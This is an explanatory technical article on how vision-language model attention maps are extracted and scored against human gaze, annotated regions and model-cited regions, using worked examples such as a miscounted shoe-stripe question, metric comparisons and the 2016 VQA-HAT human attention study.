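# Do vision-language models look where the evidence is? Attention maps compared with human gaze, annotated regions and the regions models cite

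## What is compared with what

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and produces text. In visual question answering (VQA), a common task for these models, a person supplies a picture and a written question, and the model writes an answer. To do so, the model computes weights over the parts of the image, which a researcher can lay over the picture as a heat map called an attention map. Since 2016, researchers have compared attention maps with where people look, with boxes that annotators drew around the evidence, and with the regions the model itself cites. The comparison bears on whether people and machines select the same things from a scene. It also has practical uses. For example, a radiologist who reads a machine-written report needs to know which part of the scan a finding came from (*AnswerMap*, 2026).

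*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) gives an example in which a VLM is asked how many white stripes are on the left shoe in a photograph. The photograph is 1,152 pixels wide and 750 high, and the shoe spans only 63 pixels. The model answers three, but the shoe has four stripes. When the researchers enlarge the whole photograph fourfold, the model answers four. The table below lists four different records of "where" that could accompany the wrong answer. The entries in its last column are sketches of what each record might show, not measurements.

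| Record | What it is | On the shoe photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Weights from inside the model, one for each cell of a grid over the image | High values on some cells; which ones depends on the part of the model that the researcher reads |
| Human attention map | Where people's eyes rested, or which blurred parts they chose to sharpen, during the task | Probably both shoes, since a viewer has to work out which is the left one |
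| Annotated region | A box that a person drew around the evidence | A rectangle around the left shoe, or a smaller one around the stripes |
| Cited region | A box or point that the model writes out as the place of its evidence | A few coordinates, perhaps on the shoe |

### From pixels to an answer

A VLM first cuts the image into patches, small squares that do not overlap. The AllSpark Team examined the encoder of Qwen3.8, whose patches measure 16 by 16 pixels. A vision transformer, a neural network that processes all the patches together, turns each patch into a vector. A small network then merges the vectors from each two-by-two block of patches into an image token, a single vector of the kind that a language model accepts. (Similarly, words and pieces of words become text tokens.) Each image token here stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so the photograph becomes a grid of about 36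 by 23 tokens, and the shoe is two tokens wide.

Other models divide images into coarser or finer grids. For an image of 896 by 896 pixels, *VTCBench* (2025) reports 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in its successor, Qwen3-VL. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 computes 4,096 patches for an image of that size and then averages them down to 256 tokens, so each token covers 56 by 56 pixels. An attention map over image tokens can be no finer than the token grid, and in Gemma 3 the whole shoe would be about the size of one cell.

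Patches also exchange information inside the vision transformer, so a token over the shoe contains information about whatever surrounds the shoe. To measure this effect, the AllSpark Team cropped an image more and more tightly around one 32-pixel square, keeping the square's scale and pixels the same, and compared its final token with the one it had in the full image. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, fell to 0.389 for the smallest crops. Unrelated tokens scored 0.264. A high weight on a cell therefore identifies the token that the model drew on, but only roughly the pixels.

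The image tokens then enter a language model, the decoder. In the models studied in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025), the image tokens come first, followed by the question tokens and then a token that opens the answer. At the last position, the decoder computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. If the answer is "There are three stripes", the decoder can draw on the image, the question and the words "There are" when it produces "three".

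Attention is the mechanism by which it draws on them. Each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, which the model computes from the token with learned matrices. For an answer token at position $t$, the weight on an earlier token $i$ is

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $q_t$ is the query of the answer token, $k_i$ is the key of token $i$, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. This function is the softmax, and Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, write the same rule in matrix form. The output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_i a_{t,i} v_i$.

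The sum in the formula's denominator runs over every token available so far, including text, so the weights on the image do not add up to one. If nine tenths of the weight falls on text, the map over the image shows how the remaining tenth is divided. When the image precedes the question, the keys of the image tokens are the same whatever the question is, as *Bits, Not Boxes* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out for the decoders it studies. Only the query changes, so a token whose key attracts nearly every query will get a high weight whether the question is about the stripes or the colour of the sky.

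### One map or a thousand

The computation above is for one attention head. Each decoder layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and passes the updated vectors to the next layer. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 in total (*How VLMs Plan What's Next*, 2026). All four models in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) have the same number. Some designs have far fewer. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) could extract maps from 784 heads in Molmo 7B-D but only 128 in Qwen3.5 9B, where only eight layers use full attention.

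This problem did not arise with the networks of 2016. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) compared the attention maps of two VQA networks with human attention. One network had two attention layers. The other produced three maps, one each for the question's words, its phrases and the whole question, and the researchers could score all three. Each map was a single distribution over the image that the network computed while answering.

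For the shoe photograph, Qwen3-VL-8B would compute close to a million weights on image tokens for every token of its answer. To turn these into one attention map, a researcher has to choose a layer and a head, or a way of averaging, and the token whose weights to read. Studies differ in which token they use. Fu and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the start of the answer. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, average the weights over all the tokens of a reasoning step. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the weights for the word in the prompt that names the target.

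These choices can reverse the finding. Fu and colleagues averaged the attention of Qwen3-VL-8B and found that the map peaked on the top-left token for 89% of questions. It peaked on the object in question for 9.7%, less often than a token picked at random would (19.3%). The corner token is an attention sink, a token that draws much attention whatever the question and contributes little to the answer. They then used attention maps to decide where to crop the images of V\*, a benchmark of small objects in large scenes. The target appeared in 2% of the crops placed by average attention, compared with 54% of those placed by a map that compares the question with a generic prompt and favours certain layers and heads. Attention weights from the same model could therefore be used to support either "it looks at the object" or "it does not", so a statement about a VLM's attention map means very little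 without a description of how the map was computed.

An attribution map looks like an attention map, but it estimates how much each part of the image affected the output. The simplest method is occlusion, which means greying out one cell of the image, asking the question again, and recording how far the probability of the original answer falls. Covering an eight-by-eight grid takes 65 runs of the model, including one with the image intact. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part, and some of them combine gradients with attention weights. An attention weight records how much one head drew from a token, but not what the later layers did with it. Occlusion measures an effect on the answer directly, but it can miss evidence that appears more than once. If the same sign hangs twice in a street scene, greying out either copy alone changes nothing, so both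 score zero.

### What each reference could reveal

Human attention maps are collected in different ways. Christian and colleagues tracked the eyes of 49 students as they described photographs. Das and colleagues gave online workers a blurred picture, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only as much of the picture as someone else would need to answer the question. Gaze includes the search for what matters, with glances at things that turn out to be irrelevant. The sharpened regions leave out much of that search because the workers already knew the answer. A VLM does not search in this sense. Christian and colleagues note that people sample a new scene to discover what is worth mentioning, whereas the models they trained read all image locations at once. "Looking" is therefore a metaphor for what a model does, and some disagreement with gaze may only reflect that the model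 does not explore.

Agreement with a human map can show that a model and people favour similar parts of a scene for the same task. It can also result from centre bias, because both people's gaze and the things they photograph tend to fall near the middle of an image. A blob in the middle of every picture would agree with people fairly well without any knowledge of the question. In contrast, Berger and colleagues found that four current VLMs put disproportionate attention weight near the border of the image, while the boxes that people draw around relevant regions lie closer to the centre.

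An annotated region is a person's judgement of where the evidence is, and comparing an attention map with it can show whether the map falls on the thing the question concerns. It is harder to decide how much the region should include. A close-up of the stripes on one shoe does not show that it is the left shoe, and *ResVision* observes that this requires the full image. Das and colleagues recognised the general problem in 2016. Any region that is enough to answer the question is still enough when enlarged, so the natural target is the smallest sufficient region. That region is badly defined in terms of pixels, because a person can often still answer after someone blacks out pixels at random. Annotators therefore decide by convention how much to include, and a map that spreads to the other shoe will score lower against a tight box even if the other shoe was part of the evidence.

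The cited region comes from the model and needs no human labels. *AnswerMap* obtains it with a separate prompt. The Qwen3-VL models receive a description of something in the image and return the coordinates of its centre, while InternVL models return a box. Comparing the cited region with the attention map can show whether the model's text and its attention weights indicate the same place. But the decoder generates the coordinates token by token, like any other answer, and in reply to a different prompt. Nothing in the procedure ties them to the computation that produced "three", so a model could miscount the stripes and still locate the shoe perfectly.

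### Agreement, dependence and correctness

People often treat three questions as one: whether the map agrees with the reference, whether the answer depended on the region that the map marks, and whether the answer was right. This mistake is easy to make when a heat map sits neatly on the right object.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard account of why the first two differ. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. They argue that neither human judgement nor human labels can test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would need no explanation, and labels encode what the model should have done. On this view, agreement with human gaze or an annotator's box measures plausibility, however precise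 the score. The distinction matters most when the model's answer is wrong. A faithful map for the answer "three" should show whatever led to that answer, which may not be the four stripes.

In the shoe example, each property can hold without the other two. Suppose the map peaks on the left shoe and the model answers three. The researcher greys out the shoe and the model still answers three, because three stripes are common on shoes and it can get that number from the question alone. The map agrees with the annotator's box, but the answer did not depend on the shoe and is wrong. Now suppose the map peaks on the right shoe, which has three stripes, and greying it out changes the answer. The map is faithful, but it misses the box and the original answer is still wrong. Finally, suppose the left shoe does have three stripes, but the map peaks in an empty corner and greying out that corner doesn't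 change the answer. The answer is correct, but the map is not faithful and misses the box.

These cases are invented, but the literature contains similar examples of each. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to read a word in an image, it answered "ama" instead of "moma", a mistake that would be hard to make without using the right part of the image. Across four models, they found that attention to the annotated answer region was similarly strong whether the answer was right or wrong. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that models that explain themselves at length can also attend to the correct region while stating a wrong attribute in the text.

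Correct answers are weak evidence that the model used the image as intended. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise this doubt about benchmark scores in general in *Seeing without Looking*. Xi and colleagues replaced part of the learned attention weights with random noise, and accuracy stayed comparable or rose on most of their datasets. A map drawn from the replaced weights would have shown noise for many correct answers. Researchers disagree about how far this undermines attention as an explanation.

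Dependence is the hardest of the three to establish. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, took the question "Is there a tennis racket?" and used the human-drawn box as the map, so agreement was perfect by construction. They then deleted the marked region step by step, and the model's confidence in its answer barely changed. They attribute this to the test, because the text alone can support the answer, so deleting image evidence gives a low score to a map that may well mark what the model used. A blunter reading is that the answer did not depend on the racket. Both can be true, because deletion tests only whether the model needed a region given everything else that remained, and a model can use a region it does not need.

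Even when deletion lowers accuracy, this does not show that the model's answer can be trusted. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points in three families of VLM, yet the correlation between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was right was 0.001. The size of the drop varies widely between models and tests. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the attended regions lowered a model's accuracy on V\* from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of regions at random lowered it by 6.1 points, and only the loss beyond that can count as dependence on the regions the map marked.

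## How maps are extracted and scored

A researcher has to choose which layers, heads and token to read, how to combine the attention weights into a map, and which formula to use to compare the map with gaze or a box, a choice that can reverse the conclusion on its own.

### Maps from attention weights alone

The simplest method averages the heads of one layer. For a layer $\ell$ with $H$ heads, the value for image token $i$ is

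$$\bar a_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{t,i}^{(\ell,h)}$$

where $a_{t,i}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to image token $i$ when the model processes token $t$. Zhang and colleagues compute this average for every layer and report the layers separately. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, aggregate all heads in all layers, which is fast and needs no gradients.

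Averaging treats all heads as equally important. Suppose 2 of 32 heads put half their weight on the left shoe, and the other 30 put half of theirs on a sink in the corner. The average gives the sink 0.47 and the shoe 0.03, even if the two heads on the shoe determine the answer.

Selecting heads avoids this dilution, but the grounds for selection matter. For their transformer decoders, Christian and colleagues kept the one head whose map best matched human fixations, which favours plausibility. They used cross-validation, choosing the head on some images and scoring it on others, because the best of many heads will match partly by luck on the images used to choose it. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) instead selects heads by their effect on the output, which favours faithfulness. It estimates how far the score of a generated word would fall if a head could no longer attend to the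 image, and keeps the heads with the largest estimates. For the word "sheep" in one caption, this left 71 of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5.

An average over one layer also leaves out the layers below. The answer token may pick up the shoe indirectly, through a word in the question that attended to the shoe earlier. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to follow these indirect routes. They average the heads of each layer into a matrix $W^{(\ell)}$, whose rows hold the weights of each token on all the others. A transformer layer adds the output of attention to the vector that was already there, so they mix in the identity matrix $I$ in equal parts. Then they multiply through the layers:

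$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \tilde A = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

The map is the answer token's row of $\tilde A$, restricted to the image tokens. In a two-layer model, for example, the answer token might give 0.6 of its attention weight to the word "shoe" in the upper layer, and "shoe" might give 0.5 of its weight to an image patch in the lower layer. Rollout halves each weight, so this route contributes $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.075$ to the patch's score, which is the sum over all such routes.

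Rollout treats information as if it mixed linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. It leaves out the content of the value vectors and the processing between attention steps. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by blanking it out. At the last layer, the rank correlation with importance was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the weights with gradients instead, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.13.

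Their six-layer model let every token attend to every other. In a VLM's decoder, tokens can attend only to earlier ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will then favour the start of the sequence, where the image often is. *AtMan* (2023) reports a different distortion, with large artefacts on the last two image patches. In both cases, a token's position affects its value on the map. Rollout also doesn't use the model's output, so a map computed at the last token of the prompt would be the same whether the model went on to answer "three" or "four".

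### Maps that use gradients

Gradient methods start from a particular output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed theirs for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and produce a stack of feature maps, each recording where one learned feature occurs. Let $y^c$ be the score of answer $c$ before the softmax, and $A^k_{ij}$ the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions to get one weight per feature map, adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

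$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

If feature map $k$ responds to stripes, and a stronger response would raise the score of "three", then $\alpha_k^c$ is positive and the map highlights the striped areas. The method needs a layer that represents high-level features and preserves their positions. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, that layer was a 14-by-14 grid, so the maps are coarse. Enlarging such a grid can also add shapes unrelated to the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) traces the square blocks in some of these maps to a 7-by-7 grid that the software had enlarged 32 times.

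Most VLMs have no final convolutional layer, so researchers adapt Grad-CAM in different ways. Some use the attention maps of the last layer's heads as the feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published practice, reports that several methods called Grad-CAM multiply each attention weight by its own gradient and never compute a weight per feature map. The order of operations can also matter. Suppose two heads give a patch weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with gradients of +1 and −1. Averaging the weights and gradients first gives $0.5 \times 0 = 0$. Multiplying first, dropping the negative product and then averaging gives 0.4. Two papers could therefore both report "Grad-CAM" results for the same model but show different maps.

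Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined gradients with the layer-by-layer tracking of rollout. In each layer, they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the output score with respect to it, drop the negative products and average over heads. They then add the result to a running relevancy matrix $R$, which starts as the identity:

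$$\bar A^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^{(\ell,h)} \odot A^{(\ell,h)}\big)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A^{(\ell)}R$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign keeps only positive values. The map is again one row of $R$. This rule is for models that process image and text tokens in one sequence, and Chefer and colleagues give further rules for models that keep them in separate sequences. They object that rollout cannot distinguish contributions for an output from those against it, so relevance accumulates where it should cancel.

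The original method explains a single output, but a VLM writes several tokens, so *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) adapts it by computing gradients for selected tokens of the answer. The adapted method can still misjudge what would happen if a patch were removed, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change. Gradient maps that work well on image classifiers also don't necessarily work well on VLMs. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 11 existing methods and found that none was consistently faithful and that Grad-CAM did poorly.

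### Relative attention

Zhang and colleagues deal with sinks by running the model twice on the same image. One run uses the question $q$, and the other uses a generic prompt $q'$, "Write a general description of the image." Dividing one attention map by the other, token by token, gives relative attention:

$$a_i^{\text{rel}} = \frac{a_i(x,q)}{a_i(x,q')}$$

A sink that receives 0.40 of the attention under both prompts gets a value of 1. A shoe token that receives 0.02 for the question about stripes and 0.005 for the generic prompt gets a value of 4.

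The division works if the sink attracts about the same weight under both prompts and the generic prompt does not draw attention to the evidence. The second condition can fail when the question is about the main subject of the picture. In a portrait, a description and a question about the sitter's expression may both draw attention to the face, and the division would then flatten the peak there. Very small values are also a problem, because a patch of empty floor that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0004 gets the same ratio of 4 as the shoe.

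### Models with several encoders or resolutions

All these methods give one value per token. Mapping those values onto the image requires knowing which area each token represents, but in many models a token doesn't correspond to a single area. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and the original Qwen-VL pass the image patches through a small transformer that condenses them into a fixed number of tokens, each of which can draw on the whole image. To get a value for each patch, Zhang and colleagues multiply the answer's attention weight on each condensed token by that token's attention weight on the patch, then add up the products. They average the heads but still get a separate map for each pairing of a language model layer with a layer of the small transformer. InstructBLIP has 32 of the former and 6 of the latter, so a single question yields 192 maps.

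Other models encode an image at more than one resolution, so the left shoe has tokens in each version. If the low-resolution token over the shoe receives 0.02 of the attention and four high-resolution tokens over the same area receive 0.01 each, the shoe gets 0.06 when all five are added and 0.04 when only the high-resolution tokens are counted. The ratio between the two versions will vary across the image, so the choice of which tokens to count changes the shape of the map as well as its scale. With several encoders, the grids may not match, and a Grad-CAM map from one encoder leaves out information that came through the others.

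Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, consider it unreliable to trace tokens back to places in the image, so they work on the pixels instead. They search for a mask over the input image such that blurring the marked region makes the model's original answer much less likely, while showing only that region keeps it likely. All encoders and crops use the same masked image, so no tracing is needed. They score only the parts of the answer that depend on the image. In an answer that names Leonardo da Vinci, "ardo" follows "Leon" whatever the image shows, so scoring it would reveal little about where the evidence was. The drawback is that every answer needs a separate optimisation, which may not find the best mask.

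### Scores

Below, $M_i$ is the map's value in cell $i$ of an $n$-cell grid, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ values, and $B$ is the set of cells inside an annotated box.

Spearman rank correlation compares two whole maps. It replaces the values in the model's map and the human map by their ranks, $r^M$ and $r^H$, and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks:

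$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(r^M, r^H)}{\sigma_{r^M}\,\sigma_{r^H}}$$

Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated maps. It uses only the order of the cells by weight, so a sink that holds 40% of the weight distorts the score no more than one that barely ranks first. But the order of cells in an empty sky affects the score as much as the order of cells on the shoe.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) takes a set $P$ of cells that people looked at, or that lie in the box, and a set $N$ of other cells. It is the probability that a random member of $P$ has a higher value than a random member of $N$, with ties counting half:

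$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{p\in P}\sum_{m\in N}\Big(\mathbf 1[M_p > M_m] + \tfrac12\mathbf 1[M_p = M_m]\Big)$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) explain in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that a map can spread low values over many irrelevant places and lose very little AUC.

Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) does respond to the size of the values. It is the average height of the map at the places $F$ where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean:

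$$\text{NSS} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\frac{M_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The chance level for NSS is 0. To score a map against a box, a researcher can use the box's cells as $F$. A strong sink raises $\sigma$, which pulls NSS towards zero even when the evidence stands out from everything except the sink.

The remaining scores were made for boxes. The share of attention inside the box is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i\in B}M_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_i}$$

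which *Score-CAM* (2019) calls the energy-based pointing game. Under uniform attention, it equals the fraction of the image that the box covers, so a share of 0.3 is poor for a box over half the picture and excellent for one over a hundredth of it. Zhang and colleagues correct for size with the attention ratio, which divides the attention in the box by its average over all boxes $B'$ of the same size:

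$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_{i\in B}M_i}{\operatorname{mean}_{B'}\sum_{i\in B'}M_i}$$

They apply the ratio to relative attention, but it can be computed for any map. A value of 1 means no preference for the box. They interpret larger values using Markov's inequality. If the ratio is 4, at most a quarter of all boxes of that size hold at least as much attention as this one.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game. A map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the annotated object and a miss otherwise, and the result for a dataset is

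$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

The rest of the map does not affect the score. Selvaraju and colleagues criticise the pointing game for measuring only precision, since a map that finds one of five annotated shoes scores the same hit as a map that finds all five. *Does Explainability Transfer?* notes that compact maps near the centre can reach the game's maximum score, so it relies instead on the share of the map that falls inside the object's exact outline.

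### The human ceiling and centre bias

People don't all look at exactly the same places, so a model should not have to match any one person perfectly. The human ceiling, which is how much people agree with each other, shows how much agreement to expect from a model. Christian and colleagues computed the average rank correlation between pairs of participants and got 0.272 when people described where someone in the photograph was directing their attention, and 0.248 when they described the scene. A model that correlates with people at only 0.20, on a scale up to 1, therefore reaches nearly three quarters of the agreement between two people on the first task.

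"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for this figure, because a model can exceed it. Suppose that each person's map is a shared pattern plus independent quirks, and that two people's maps correlate at 0.272. A model that captured the shared pattern exactly would then correlate at about $\sqrt{0.272} \approx 0.52$ with each person's map. A model that reaches 100% of a ceiling computed between pairs of people therefore does as well as a random other person, and could still improve.

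Bylinskii and colleagues estimated a higher ceiling from 300 photographs, each viewed freely by 39 people for two seconds. They measured how well one group's fixations predict those of another group of the same size, then extrapolated to groups of unlimited size. The table compares this ceiling with the scores for a single person and for maps that contain no information about the photograph.

| Map | AUC | Shuffled AUC | NSS |
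|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited number of people | 0.92 | 0.81 | 3.29 |
| One person | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.65 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Fixations from a different photograph | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Uniform map | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The same central blob, used as the map for every photograph, scores almost as high on AUC as a real person's gaze. Without the blob as a baseline, a researcher could take an AUC of 0.75 as evidence that a model's attention resembles human gaze. NSS separates the two more clearly. Shuffled AUC removes the blob's advantage by drawing the negative cells from places where people looked in other photographs, since those places are also mostly central. However, it also gives a model little credit for correctly marking a subject in the middle of the photograph.

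The baseline also has to fit the task. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* compared human fixations with points that VLMs wrote out, on images that did not contain the search target. Human fixations leaned towards the centre in both search and free viewing, while the models' points did so only in free viewing. Centre bias could therefore raise a model's agreement with people in free viewing but not in search, regardless of how the model processed the image content. Annotated boxes also need a suitable baseline, because a blob in the centre will score above chance whenever annotators mostly mark central objects.

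### One map, several verdicts

An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. An image is divided into a 4-by-4 grid of patches, and the evidence fills the four patches at the bottom right. Each of these receives 0.08 of the attention. A sink patch in the top-left corner receives 0.40, and the other 11 patches share the remaining 0.28 equally.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
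|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **0.40** (sink) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Row 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Row 3 | 0.025 | 0.025 | **0.08** | **0.08** |
| Row 4 | 0.025 | 0.025 | **0.08** | **0.08** |

The share of attention in the box is $4 \times 0.08 = 0.32$, a little above the 0.25 that uniform attention would give. For AUC, each evidence patch has a higher value than 11 of the 12 patches outside the box and a lower value than the sink, so the score is $11/12 \approx 0.92$. For NSS, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.090, most of it due to the sink, so the score is $(0.08-0.0625)/0.090 \approx 0.19$. The map fails the pointing game because its highest value is at the sink, outside the box.

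The attention ratio depends on where the sink is. A sink in a corner patch belongs to only one of the grid's nine possible 2-by-2 boxes. The average box then holds 0.198 of the attention, which gives a ratio of $0.32/0.198 \approx 1.62$. If the sink moves to row 2, column 2, it belongs to four boxes. The average rises to 0.323 and the ratio drops to 0.99, although the attention on the evidence has not changed.

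The next table adds two ways of handling the sink. The first sets the sink to zero and rescales the rest. The second computes relative attention, assuming that attention under the generic prompt is 0.40 on the sink and 0.04 on every other patch. The reference map for Spearman correlation is one inside the box and zero outside.

| Score | No preference | Plain attention | Sink set to zero | Relative attention |
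|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in box | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NSS | 0 | 0.19 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Pointing game | 1 in 4 | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| Attention ratio, sink in corner | 1 | 1.62 | 2.08 | 2.03 |
| Attention ratio, sink at row 2, column 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 2.21 | 1.97 |

With plain attention, the scores lead to different conclusions even when each is calculated correctly. A researcher would conclude from AUC that the model finds the evidence almost perfectly, from the pointing game that it misses, and from NSS that it hardly distinguishes the evidence from the rest. AUC and Spearman correlation use only the order of the patches, in which the evidence comes right after the sink, while NSS and the share also depend on how much weight the sink receives. Once the sink is removed, the scores mostly agree.

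Published results show the same pattern. *AnswerMap* scored rollout maps from a Qwen3-VL model at the points the model gave for anomalies in images. The AUC was 0.543, slightly better than chance, but the NSS was −0.13, slightly worse than chance. This can happen when a few very high cells lift a map's mean above most of its values, because a cell can then outrank more than half of the others and still lie below the mean.

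*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) varied the extraction method while holding the model, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, and the human maps constant. The human maps came from the sharpening task of Das and colleagues, and Shen computed NSS over the top 5% of locations in each.

| Extraction method | NSS | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, average over layers | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| Attention rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 |
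| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |
| Relevancy, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |
| Relevancy, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 |

Raw attention scores well above chance on NSS but is indistinguishable from chance on rank correlation. Relevancy goes from clear disagreement with people to moderate agreement when Shen uses only the last 12 layers, a change he attributes to noise that builds up in the early layers. GLIMPSE, his own variant of the relevancy method, gives later layers more weight. Removing only this weighting lowers its rank correlation from 0.250 to −0.167. Shen reports the settings that gave the best results, so some of the agreement between this model and people may come from tuning the extraction method to produce it.

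## Early question-answering networks against human attention

In 2025, Shen used human attention maps that Das and colleagues had collected in 2016 to test the VQA networks of the time. Those networks, which researchers have long since replaced, typically combined a convolutional network for the image with a recurrent network for the question, then picked an answer from a fixed list of about a thousand. We can infer little about current VLMs from their scores, but researchers still use the human data and still have some of the same arguments about how to interpret them.

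### Sharpening a blurred picture

Eye tracking was too slow and expensive for the number of questions Das and colleagues wanted to cover, so they paid online workers to rub a blurred picture with the mouse. Each pass over an area sharpened it a little more, and the map recorded how much each area had been sharpened. The researchers tried three versions of the task.

In the first version, the worker saw the blurred picture and the question, and typed an answer. Workers often sharpened large areas lightly while they searched, then stopped too soon. For example, a worker asked to count the visible players in a picture of three might find two, answer "2" and never uncover the third. The second version also gave the correct answer and asked the worker to sharpen as little as possible while revealing enough for someone else to answer. A worker who knew there were three players kept sharpening until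 all three appeared. The third version added the original, sharp picture. This gave the worker the most information but made the task odd, because the worker had to imagine what someone who could not see the original would need.

The researchers then showed the partly sharpened pictures to new people and asked them the same questions.

| Picture shown to the second group | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
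| Sharpened by workers who did not know the answer | 75.2 |
| Sharpened by workers who knew the answer | 78.7 |
| Sharpened by workers who knew the answer and saw the original | 71.2 |
| Original picture | 80.0 |

Seeing the original made the maps worse, perhaps because it is hard to judge what a blur hides once you know what is behind it. With maps from the second version, the new viewers scored only 1.3 percentage points lower than with the full picture. The comparison does not include a fully blurred picture, so some of the 78.7% may come from guessing and from what viewers could make out in the blurred areas.

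Das and colleagues chose the second version. About 800 workers produced maps for 58,475 of the 248,349 training questions in the VQA dataset, and for 1,374 of its 121,512 validation questions. They named the collection VQA-HAT, short for "human attention". They collected three maps for each of these validation questions so that they could measure how well people agree.

### A model that never saw the question

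The researchers reduced every map to a 14-by-14 grid and compared maps by Spearman rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the weights. A single setting can make a network's weights more peaked or more even without changing that order. They scored maps from a stacked attention network, a hierarchical co-attention network and a saliency model. Three of the maps came from the co-attention network, which led the annual VQA Challenge at the time. The saliency model predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds, so it does not use the question.

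| Map | All validation questions | After removing centred human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | |

On the full set, the saliency model scored almost twice as high as any of the networks. Das and colleagues attributed this to centre bias. An artificial map weighted towards the middle of the picture had a correlation of 0.877 with the saliency model's maps and 0.458 with the human maps, so it also scored higher than every network. They suggested that people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures and tended to ask about prominent things near the middle.

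To control for centre bias, they discarded every human map that correlated positively with the central map. The saliency model's score fell to −0.063, while the best network map still scored 0.114. They concluded that, once centre bias is discounted, attention computed for a question matches human attention better than saliency computed without one.

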